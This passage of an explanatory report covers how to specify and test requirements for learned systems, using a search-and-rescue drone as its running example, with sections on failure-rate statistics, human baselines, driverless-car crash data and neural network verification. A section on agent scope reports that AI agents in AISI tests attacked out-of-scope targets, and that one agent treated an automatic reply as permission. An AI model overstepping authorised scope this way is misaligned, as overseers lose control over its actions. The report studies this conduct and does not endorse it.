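With *a* at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, and ignoring any delay in the brakes, the results are:

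| Speed and road | Braking distance | Time to recognise the pedestrian | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 13.8 m | 1.7 s | 17 |
| 50 km/h, wet | 24.1 m | 1.0 s | 10 |
| 70 km/h, dry | 27.0 m | 0.6 s | 5 |
| 70 km/h, wet | 47.3 m | None | 0 |

A network that needs eight frames to recognise a pedestrian is good enough at 50 km/h but not at 70. On a wet road at 70, even a perfect network would not be good enough. The engineers could require a faster network, a longer-range camera or a lower speed limit, and the goal does not determine which. If they make the network more sensitive, the car may also brake for shadows.

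One general reason for the gap is that safety requirements concern objects, distances and events over time, while a perception network works on pixels (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*). Even a mathematical proof about the network, let alone a good benchmark score, is therefore useful in practice only if engineers can connect it to what the car has to do.

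### What developers do in practice

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed data scientists in 2019 and were among the first to describe how machine learning changes *requirements engineering*, the work of finding out and writing down what a system must do. They concluded that the field had to rethink its methods, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025). Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025) still warn, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

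Many developers seem to specify requirements for autonomous components in the same way as for the rest of the system. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, asked 38 people about 58 autonomous components they had worked on, and found that developers had done this for 31 of them. Developers used ordinary language more than twice as often as formal specification. An uncertain environment caused moderate or major difficulty for 57 per cent of the components.

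The researchers collected these answers between April and June 2019, and only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning. The survey is therefore better evidence about autonomous systems in general than about learned behaviour. It also doesn't show whether the old methods worked, since developers may have kept them because they had nothing better.

Peng and colleagues looked for requirements in documents that machine-learning developers already write. They studied ten *model cards*, which describe a model's intended use, performance and limits, and ten *datasheets*, which do the same for data. The documents contained plenty of relevant information, but the researchers didn't always agree on what was relevant. One researcher extracted the requirements and the other two each checked a sample, disagreeing with 19 of 325 and 35 of 317. After the team wrote down shared criteria, the disagreements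 in a new sample fell to 10 and 17 of 331.

Such documents usually report how a model performs, so somebody still has to decide what performance is required. If a card gives a detection rate of 91 per cent and the rescue service copies that figure into its requirement, the requirement will be based on what the developer happened to achieve rather than what a search needs.

Testers in product-security certification depend on exact requirements. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard, a laboratory checks a product such as a firewall against a list of security claims. Patel, who used to do this work, describes in *SoK* (2026) a product whose maker claims it supports twelve combinations of encryption methods. The evaluator tries them one at a time and finds that only nine work.

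Patel argues that a learned component doesn't fit this method because its behaviour is a function rather than a list, and because people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. Patel finds it unclear what a requirement for a classifier should assert. The maker of a learned virus detector could list 10,000 known viruses, and the laboratory could check each one, but customers buy such a detector to catch viruses that aren't on any list. Patel bases the argument on the structure of the standard, not on trials of AI products. Patel's laboratory experience, from 2019 to 2021, was with network and server products.

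### "Governable" systems and agents with a limited task

Organisations often begin with principles, which are even harder to turn into a test than the drone's draft. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be *governable*. This means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and that the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences.

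The service could turn the part about switching off into the verifiable requirement that when the operator presses "stop", the drone shall begin to hover within one second. Testers can press the button in many conditions and time the response. The part about unintended consequences is much harder to turn into a requirement, because someone would have to list which consequences are unintended. Frightening a horse is probably one of them, but nobody will have listed it.

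The limits of an *agent*'s task raise the same problem. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. Its owner may tell it to stay within the authorised task, but that limit is unclear when the agent needs something the instructions don't mention.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote a list of forbidden actions that was too short, as the engineers with the robot arm had. It told agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of data. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The agents also had internet access so they could download tools, but nobody had told them what else they could or couldn't do with it. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two actions that AISI had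 not authorised, and AISI considers the gap in the instructions a possible contributing cause.

One remedy is to list what the agent may touch and forbid everything else, but an agent may still break a clear rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in AISI's September 2026 simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. The rewritten requirement was clear enough for a tester to recognise a violation, so the failure lay with the model rather than the wording.

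A requirement on scope also has to specify who can extend the task and what counts as approval. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

A prohibition is also harder to test than a task. Patel explains that an evaluator has to stage the forbidden event, see the product refuse, and show that it refused for the right reason. The reason matters because an agent that never finds a way out of its assigned network will look exactly like one that finds a way out and stays inside.

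The choice of test can reverse a comparison. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Sol did better by AISI's rates. Both findings may be correct, since the two organisations tested the models on different work. A buyer who required "the model that stays in scope more reliably" would have to specify the work before anyone could tell which model qualifies.

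### Ordinary software and human operators

Most ordinary software has no complete requirement either. The abstract of a talk, *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, notes that nobody can prove a program correct without a specification or formally justify a general conclusion from a finite set of tests. On this view, machine learning worsens an existing problem. Patel similarly observes that evaluators of certified products mostly test each claim alone and leave the combinations untested. The robot arm would be hard to specify even if programmers had written all its software by hand.

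Training changes how gaps in a requirement get filled. Suppose the requirement for a payroll program doesn't specify when an employee born on 29 February becomes entitled to a higher wage. A programmer has to pick a date and write it into the code, where a reviewer can find it, object to it and add the decision to the requirement. If the drone's requirement doesn't mention foil blankets, training still gives the network some response to them, but nobody chose that response and no reviewer can read it. The service will find out what it is only if somebody thinks to test the drone with a foil blanket.

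Human operators also start work without a complete requirement. A driving test covers a tiny share of the situations a driver will face, but the examiner already knows a great deal about how people behave. For example, a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. A newly trained network may stop for one but not the other.

People also understand much that their instructions leave out. The Department of Defense says that military plans for using a system have traditionally left many assumptions unstated for this reason, and that designers and testers of autonomous systems need those assumptions in writing. A human searcher doesn't need a rule against abandoning an injured walker to finish the search pattern, but the drone's hand-written flight software will abandon the walker unless someone has programmed it not to.

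Language models have narrowed this difference. The hospital's assistant will probably answer a question in French without a rule telling it to, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing what people usually expect. But Astra also filled a gap in its instructions when it took an automatic reply as permission to attack. Examiners have long experience of which gaps people fill sensibly, but much less experience with a model released last month.

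## Can a requirement be stated as a failure rate or as human-level performance?

The rescue service can't describe the right response to every hillside, but it could limit how often the drone fails or require it to do as well as a person. Checking a failure-rate limit can take more flights than anyone can make, and a comparison with people depends on which people the testers measure.

### What a failure rate has to specify

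A limit of one failure in a thousand needs a unit, such as frames or searches. A network that processes one frame a second and gets one in a thousand wrong makes three or four errors an hour. A drone that carries out four searches a day and fails in one in a thousand has a failure about once every eight months.

The position of the probability in a requirement also changes what the requirement means. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) extended a NASA tool that translates restricted English into mathematical logic, so that engineers can write requirements with probabilities. They decided against putting the probability at the start. Suppose the service wrote, "With probability at least 0.9, whenever a person comes into view, the drone shall mark them within ten seconds." If only one flight in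 twenty passes over anybody, a drone that never marks anyone meets the condition on 95 per cent of flights, and so satisfies the requirement. The service should instead write, "Whenever a person comes into view, the drone shall, with probability at least 0.9, mark them within ten seconds." More developers will have to write such requirements, because the EU's AI Act requires tests of high-risk systems against probabilistic thresholds.

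### How many trials without a failure are enough

One of the drone's worst possible failures is to report that it searched a gully it never flew over. Suppose the service will accept this in fewer than one search in a thousand. If the drone fails with probability *p* in each search, and the searches are independent, the chance of *n* searches without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The service wants a drone at the limit to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, so it sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for *n*:

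*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

For small values of *p*, this is close to 3 ÷ *p*.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free searches needed | Time at four searches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 8 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 2,050 years |

Engineers describe this result as 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a drone with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the drone has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

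A drone that meets the requirement can also easily fail the test. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 searches without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, its failure rate would have to be about one twenty-eighth of the limit.

### After one failure, and in ten conditions

If the drone fails once in 2,995 searches, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 in a thousand. They would need about 4,740 searches to allow for one failure and still support the original claim, and about 6,300 to allow for two.

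The testers have to choose the plan before they start. If they aim for 2,995 searches without a failure and extend the test to 4,740 only when a failure occurs, a drone whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability evidence has to come from the same version of the software, so if the developer repairs the fault, the earlier searches no longer count directly.

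The service may also want the limit to hold separately in ten conditions, such as snow, fog and bracken. It then needs 2,995 clean searches in each, or 29,950 in all, which takes over 20 years. Even a drone ten times better than required in every condition would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing all 29,950 searches without a failure. If the service spreads its original 2,995 searches evenly over the ten conditions, a clean record supports a limit of only about 1 in 100 in each.

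### Rates too low to test

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that some systems need *ultra-high reliability*, a level so high that nobody could run enough failure-free tests to confirm it. The classic papers on this problem are Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993). For example, a common target for the most critical aircraft functions is at most one failure in a billion hours. The formula gives 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, or 340 years for a fleet of a thousand.

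Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the car's death rate is 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, when some deaths do occur, would take about 5 billion miles.

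A limit this strict may still be right for the public. But a road test can't show whether the cars meet it before they go on sale, so the maker also needs other evidence.

### Whether the trials resemble real use

The formula assumes that the trials are representative of real use. Suppose the drone falsely reports a gully as searched in 2 per cent of searches in snow and never at other times. If a tenth of real searches take place in snow, the overall rate is 1 in 500, twice the limit, but the drone would still pass any number of test flights in summer.

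Designs that help testers find important factors usually differ on purpose from the mix of conditions in real use. In the 32-search design, for example, half of the flights take place at dusk, though dusk may account for a tenth of real searches. The testers can correct for this by estimating the failure rate in each condition and weighting it by how often the condition occurs, but only for conditions they flew in.

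The trials also have to be independent, which repeated flights over the same gully are not. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) also assume independence for a driverless car's safety monitor, which decides whether to allow or overrule the car's next move. They call this assumption approximate at best, because one decision can affect the next.

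Engineers also have to recognise failures in order to count them. When the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and Salako and Muhammad note that the answer depends on the traffic model used.

A language model under attack may have no stable failure rate to estimate, because an attacker who finds a prompt that causes a failure will use it repeatedly, even if that prompt would come up only once in a million ordinary conversations.

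### Starting from what engineers already know

The 3 ÷ *p* rule leaves out everything the engineers knew before the first flight. Suppose the drone's flight software includes a short hand-written check that compares the flight path with the map before it marks a gully as searched. Engineers can inspect that check line by line, which gives them some reason to expect few false reports.

Bayesian methods combine prior confidence with test results. They normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, and engineers can seldom justify so much detail. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires the assessor to state only one belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is at or below our design goal." Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least confidence after the test.

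With no failures, the least favourable case is easy to describe. If *θ* is the prior confidence, *ε* the design goal and *p* the required limit, a good drone fails at exactly the rate *ε*, and a bad one fails just above *p*, where it is hardest to catch. After *n* clean searches, the confidence that the drone meets the limit is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a design goal of 1 in 100,000, the service needs this many clean searches to reach 95 per cent confidence:

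| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean searches needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows the method's main weakness. An assessor who starts out 95 per cent confident doesn't need to fly the drone at all. The requirement then depends on that person's judgement, so the service has to examine the reasons for that judgement as carefully as it would examine test results.

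For driverless cars, the number of test miles needed also depends on the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues find that 69 million fatality-free miles are enough for the comparison with human deaths if the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets a design goal of being a hundred times safer than people. With only 10 per cent confidence, the figure is 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million. Fatality-free miles also can't show that the car is safer than the design goal, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates.

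A few failures can eliminate the saving in test miles. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has caused 43 deaths and whose maker wants to show that it is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The conventional calculation requires about 5 billion miles, but the conservative Bayesian one requires 79 billion, even with 90 per cent prior confidence.

Moving to a new city can also require many more test miles. Suppose a car has completed its 69 million clean miles in one city. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the car will be at least as safe in a second city, the maker needs about 19 million more miles there. At 80 per cent confidence, the maker needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. The assessor's confidence in the design goal applied to the first city, and for the second the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no more dangerous.

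Salako and Muhammad found a further problem when there are two kinds of failure, such as missed people and false marks. It arises when an assessor assumes that no drone is perfect but sets no minimum rate for each kind of failure. The least favourable belief is then that a good drone almost never makes false marks. After a single false mark, the conservative confidence falls to zero, and no number of clean searches can restore it. An assessor who knows only that "one failure" occurred can recover confidence with more searches, so deleting the type of failure from the log would make the drone look better. The assessor can avoid this problem by assuming a tiny minimum rate for each kind of failure, provided they can justify it.

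### What "as well as humans" might mean

The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems that a requirement such as "detects targets as well as humans" is ambiguous. Comparing a system with people seems to avoid the choice of a number, but the requirement could refer to the best person or the average one, to people's peak or typical performance, or to how often they do badly.

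Suppose five rescuers each watch video from the hillside and look for the same 100 volunteers. They find 92, 88, 84, 78 and 58, an average of 80. The drone finds 84. The results for fresh and tired rescuers in the table are also invented.

| Reading of the requirement | Rescuers | Drone | Does the drone pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rescuer | 80 found | 84 found | Yes |
| Best rescuer | 92 found | 84 found | No |
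| Average in the first hour of a shift | 88 found | 84 found | No |
| Average in the fourth hour | 72 found | 84 found | Yes |
| Volunteers missed in the open | 1 missed | 4 missed | No |

The service can resolve the ambiguity by choosing a row before the test. If it now relies on tired volunteers late in the day, the fourth-hour average may be the fairest comparison. If its best searcher always watches the screen, the drone has to match her.

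A "best human" score can also be one that no single person achieved. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark for finding the words in a text that express an emotion, had three people mark each example. Its "best" score used whichever person did best on each example. Many language models beat the average person, but only one beat the "best" score, and only slightly, on one of the two tasks. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them is right 99.2 per cent of the time. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would beat each person but score below the three combined in this way.

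### Testing for "no worse than"

Finding no significant difference between a drone and people does not show that the drone is as good, though testers often conclude that it is. A test with too few searches will seldom detect even a large difference. If rescuers find 18 of 20 volunteers and the drone finds 14, the gap of 20 percentage points is not statistically significant.

A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the drone. The service first chooses a *margin*, the largest shortfall it would accept. The drone passes only if the testers can rule out a shortfall as large as the margin. If *h* and *d* are the shares of people that the rescuers and the drone find, and each searches for *n* people, the upper limit on the shortfall with 95 per cent confidence is

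(*h* − *d*) + 1.645 × √{[*h*(1 − *h*) + *d*(1 − *d*)] ÷ *n*}

Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. The rescuers find 360 of 400 people, or 90 per cent, and the drone finds 356 of another 400, or 89 per cent. The upper limit on the drone's shortfall is 4.6 points, so the drone passes. With the same percentages but only 200 people in each group, the limit would be 6.0 points and the drone would fail. Drug trials usually allow only a 2.5 per cent risk of passing an inferior product. Under that standard, the limit with 400 people in each group would be 5.2 points, and the drone would also fail.

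The margin determines most of the cost. If the drone and the rescuers really are equally good, at 90 per cent, and the service wants an 80 per cent chance of showing it, it needs these numbers:

| Margin | People to find in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 112 |
| 5 points | 445 |
| 2 points | 2,779 |

The rescue service can't choose the margin by statistics alone. If it sets a margin of 5 percentage points, it accepts that the drone may miss up to 5 more people in every 100 than its rescuers would. It needs a reason to accept that, such as the half-hour that the drone saves on the way to the hill. It should also keep comparing later drones with people. If it compares each drone only with the one before, a drone that finds 85 per cent of people could replace one that finds 90 per cent, and then be replaced by one that finds 80 per cent, because each is within 5 points of its predecessor.

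### Image changes that people tolerate

Human performance can also set a limit for a single component. Hu and colleagues proposed requiring a network to cope with the image changes that people can handle. Two years later, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) developed this into a full method in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* and tested it with about 2,000 people and eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and altered brightness.

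Researchers measured how much each change, such as frost, degraded a picture on a scale from 0 (no visible damage) to 1. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car. The researchers sorted the answers by the amount of change and found the point at which people began to do significantly worse, which was 0.84 for frost. The first requirement is therefore that the network's accuracy must not fall when frost changes a picture by 0.84 or less. The second is that the network's answers must stay consistent when frost changes a picture by up to 0.91. Testers can check consistency without knowing the right answers, so they can use the second requirement with unlabelled video.

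The researchers then tested ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, on pictures with random speckle. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with an upper limit of about 1.5 points, and the network failed the test. But the method requires 95 per cent confidence that accuracy didn't fall at all, which makes it a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero. Even a network that speckle didn't affect would fail 95 per cent of the time. ResNet50 would have passed with a margin of 2 points.

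The method also compares the network only with its own performance on undamaged pictures. In a small worked example by Hu and colleagues, a network meets the accuracy requirement even though it gets only one picture in three right, both before and after a change in brightness. The service would therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on undamaged pictures.

The limits apply only to pictures like those in the experiment. For a second collection with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The limits probably also depend on viewing time. A rescuer who can study the screen for ten seconds may recognise a person through heavier frost, which would make the requirement on the network stricter.

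### Weak human baselines in AI evaluation

A comparison is only as good as its *human baseline*, the measured human performance on the same task. If the testers recruit people who have never searched a hillside, and those people find only 70 per cent of the volunteers, a poor drone will pass.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system, and recruiting a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but not one about replacing trained rescuers. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 experts. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. At least two attempted each task with the same computing and time budgets as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the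 baseline.

Even skilled people often fail at hard tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), professionals with an average of about five years' experience made 558 attempts at tasks from the two harder collections, and 286 of those attempts succeeded. An evaluator who assumed that experts always succeed would have set the human baseline at almost twice the measured success rate.

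Other evaluators borrow a baseline from earlier research. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes most of its human scores from published studies. In one picture-recognition task, its pictures are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would probably score higher on them than the borrowed baseline, so the agents look better against humans than they should.

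The labels treated as correct answers can also be doubtful. *HUME* (2025) compared people with 13 models on tasks such as sorting and matching texts. The people ranked fourth overall, and the models' scores fell outside the margin of error for the human score in 14 of 26 tasks. This often happened where the people disagreed. A "superhuman" score on such a task may mean only that the model reproduces quirks in the labels.

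Readers can judge a human baseline only if the evaluator describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the evaluators recruited them and how the human test differed from the model's. An evaluator who has no human baseline should explain why.

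### The careful and competent driver

Some laws already use human performance as a standard for machines. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles with the aim of making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy.

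If such drivers cover 3 per cent of the miles and have 30 per cent of the crashes, everyone else crashes at 72 per cent of the average rate. A driverless car that crashed at 80 per cent of the average rate would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful ones. Applying this standard to crash records would require deciding which drivers were careful, and police databases seldom contain enough detail for that.

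UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, comes closer to a requirement that a tester can check. It prohibits the system from causing any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance defines an imaginary competent and careful driver numerically. When another car cuts in, for example, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, then 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Engineers can calculate whether this driver would have avoided the crash, and if so, the system should avoid it too. The numbers are precise, but they cover only a few kinds of motorway event.

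### Crash rates of driverless cars and people

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has enough mileage to compare its crash rates directly with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. At junctions, the cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. Waymo's own researchers wrote the paper, so an outside check is useful.

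In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research body, published a comparison of crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses reports that companies must send to the federal government for the driverless cars' crashes, and state police databases for human crashes. The data included about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles in four cities (Lewinsky, *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*). Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people normally report to the police. They also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and ran into the car in front 91 per cent less often (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

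The advantage varies widely by city. Streetsblog USA (2026) gives reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 in Los Angeles, but only 35 in San Francisco, and Lewinsky describes Austin as an exception. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent rules on which crashes must be reported to the police may explain the differences. The researchers also name differences in reporting as a main difficulty, because driverless-car companies have to report even light contact, while human drivers often report nothing. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal data.

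Waymo publishes its own running comparison, which had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026. It shows how much the benchmark matters:

| Crashes with any reported injury, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars have similar injury rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, so most of the difference between the two cities' reductions comes from the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts that benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises it to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

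The advantage is still too large for any one of these choices to explain. It also appears in insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage. Its results also favour the automated cars, although this method can't show whether they crash less often overall.

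The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes over that distance, Waymo's cars would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo also added cities and updated its software over that period, so not all of those miles are evidence about its current cars.

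## What can be required and checked when correct behaviour cannot be fully specified?

Besides a failure rate or a comparison with human performance, the rescue service can set narrower requirements for the drone and its developer. It can require the network's answers to follow a rule, such as staying the same when the picture barely changes, or require a separate safeguard that keeps the drone within a limit in flight. It can also set requirements for the training data and the way the developer works. Each of these is easier to check than "detect people", but a drone could meet all of them and still miss people.

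### Rules for the network's answers

A *property* is a rule that the network's answers must follow over a stated range of inputs. The service could write three kinds:

- *Robustness.* If no pixel in a given picture changes by more than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255, the network shall still mark the person.
- *Monotonicity.* If a person becomes warmer against the ground, up to body temperature, and nothing else in the thermal picture changes, the network's confidence shall not fall.
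- *A relation between two inputs.* If the picture is a mirror image of another, the marks shall be mirror images too. Testers call this a metamorphic relation.

Testers can check the mirror rule on unlabelled video. Suppose they run 5,000 frames and their mirror images through the network, and in 200 pairs it marks a person in one picture but not the other. At least one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 200 of the 10,000 answers, or 2 per cent, are wrong. The true error rate could be far higher, because a network that misses a walker under a bush may miss her in the mirror image too.

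A required property can also be wrong. Without the words "up to body temperature", for example, the monotonicity rule would stop the network from rejecting a sun-baked rock for being too hot.

### How a proof works

Testing pairs of pictures can reveal violations but can't rule them out. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to check every input in a range at once. The engineer states a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and a program searches for a *counterexample*, an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second. If the program shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

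Take a toy network that receives one number, *x*, the change in a picture's brightness, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. It has two neurons and produces a score:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), score = 3 − *h*₁ − *h*₂

The network marks a person if the score is above 1.5, and the property to check is that the mark never disappears. A quick check is to work out the range of each neuron. Both *h*₁ and *h*₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. That doesn't prove the property, because 1 is below 1.5. But this estimate is too low, since the two neurons can't both equal 1.

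The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is 0 or more, *h*₂ is 0 and the score is 3 − *x*, which is at least 2. If *x* is 0 or less, *h*₁ is 0 and the score is 3 + *x*, which is also at least 2. These cover every possible *x*, so the mark never disappears.

Each ReLU neuron is either off, with an output of 0, or on. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits, so programs try to avoid checking the two cases separately for each neuron. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a method that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that this method solves the straightforward linear equations first and puts off the on-or-off choices, many of which turn out not to matter.

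The researchers tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice. One property is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network shall not advise that no turn is needed.

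Ten such properties, some checked on all 45 networks, make 186 problems. Verifying each one originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verification programs that still uses these problems. In July 2026, three programs solved all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample gives an engineer the exact positions and speeds at which the network breaks the rule.

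ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof because its inputs are measurements such as distance and speed. An engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of those numbers. The drone's network receives pixels, and nobody can define the range of pixel values that shows a person lying in bracken. The properties to be proved have to be defined around particular pictures, so each proof covers one picture and others with nearly the same pixel values.

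### What the programs could prove in 2026

The table gives results for the contest's overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network and property | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, after changes to some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small version of the YOLO object detector, after small changes to the picture | 66 | 0 | 6 |
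| Indoor object recognition, after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to verify | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The YOLO result is the closest to the drone case. The property checked is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object with enough confidence. But the detector takes 52 by 52 pixel images, and its designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one. The camera movements in the indoor test are about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the drone moves much further than that between frames.

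Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this lowers its accuracy. One of the contest's networks sorts small colour pictures into ten classes. It is correct on 57 per cent of ordinary test pictures, and α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35 per cent that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 8 out of 255. Networks trained in the usual way classify well over 90 per cent of such pictures correctly, but without these proofs.

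Properties that compare two inputs used to be awkward to state because the contest's standard language couldn't describe a rule that involves running the same network twice. A version released in 2026 can describe such rules. One new set of 50 problems concerns monotonicity in ACAS Xu, and four programs found violations in all of them. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of these problems from their proposers, so it isn't clear whether the violations would matter to a pilot.

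The verification programs can also make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. A false claim of proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network. On 200 problems with small vision transformers (a newer type of image network), α,β-CROWN proved 123, but the tenth-placed program, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample. However, the designers had removed most of the problems known to have counterexamples, so we can't tell from the contest whether ACT's other 77 proofs are sound. The organisers want programs to eventually submit their proofs for checking.

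### A monitor that takes over

The drone's hand-written software currently does all the flying. Suppose the developer offers a version in which a learned component also steers, so that the drone can drop down for a closer look. The service can't predict every command the learned component will give, but it can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks the system during use and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. Zheng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, called a Simplex architecture, in which a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over from the learned one.

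The requirement might be that the drone shall stay at least 15 metres above the ground and trees, whatever the learned component commands. If *v* is the speed of descent, *t* the delay before the drone reacts, *a* the rate at which it can slow down, and *e* the largest error in the measured height, the monitor has to take over at

height = 15 + *vt* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*) + *e*

With a delay of half a second and a height error of 3 metres, the results are:

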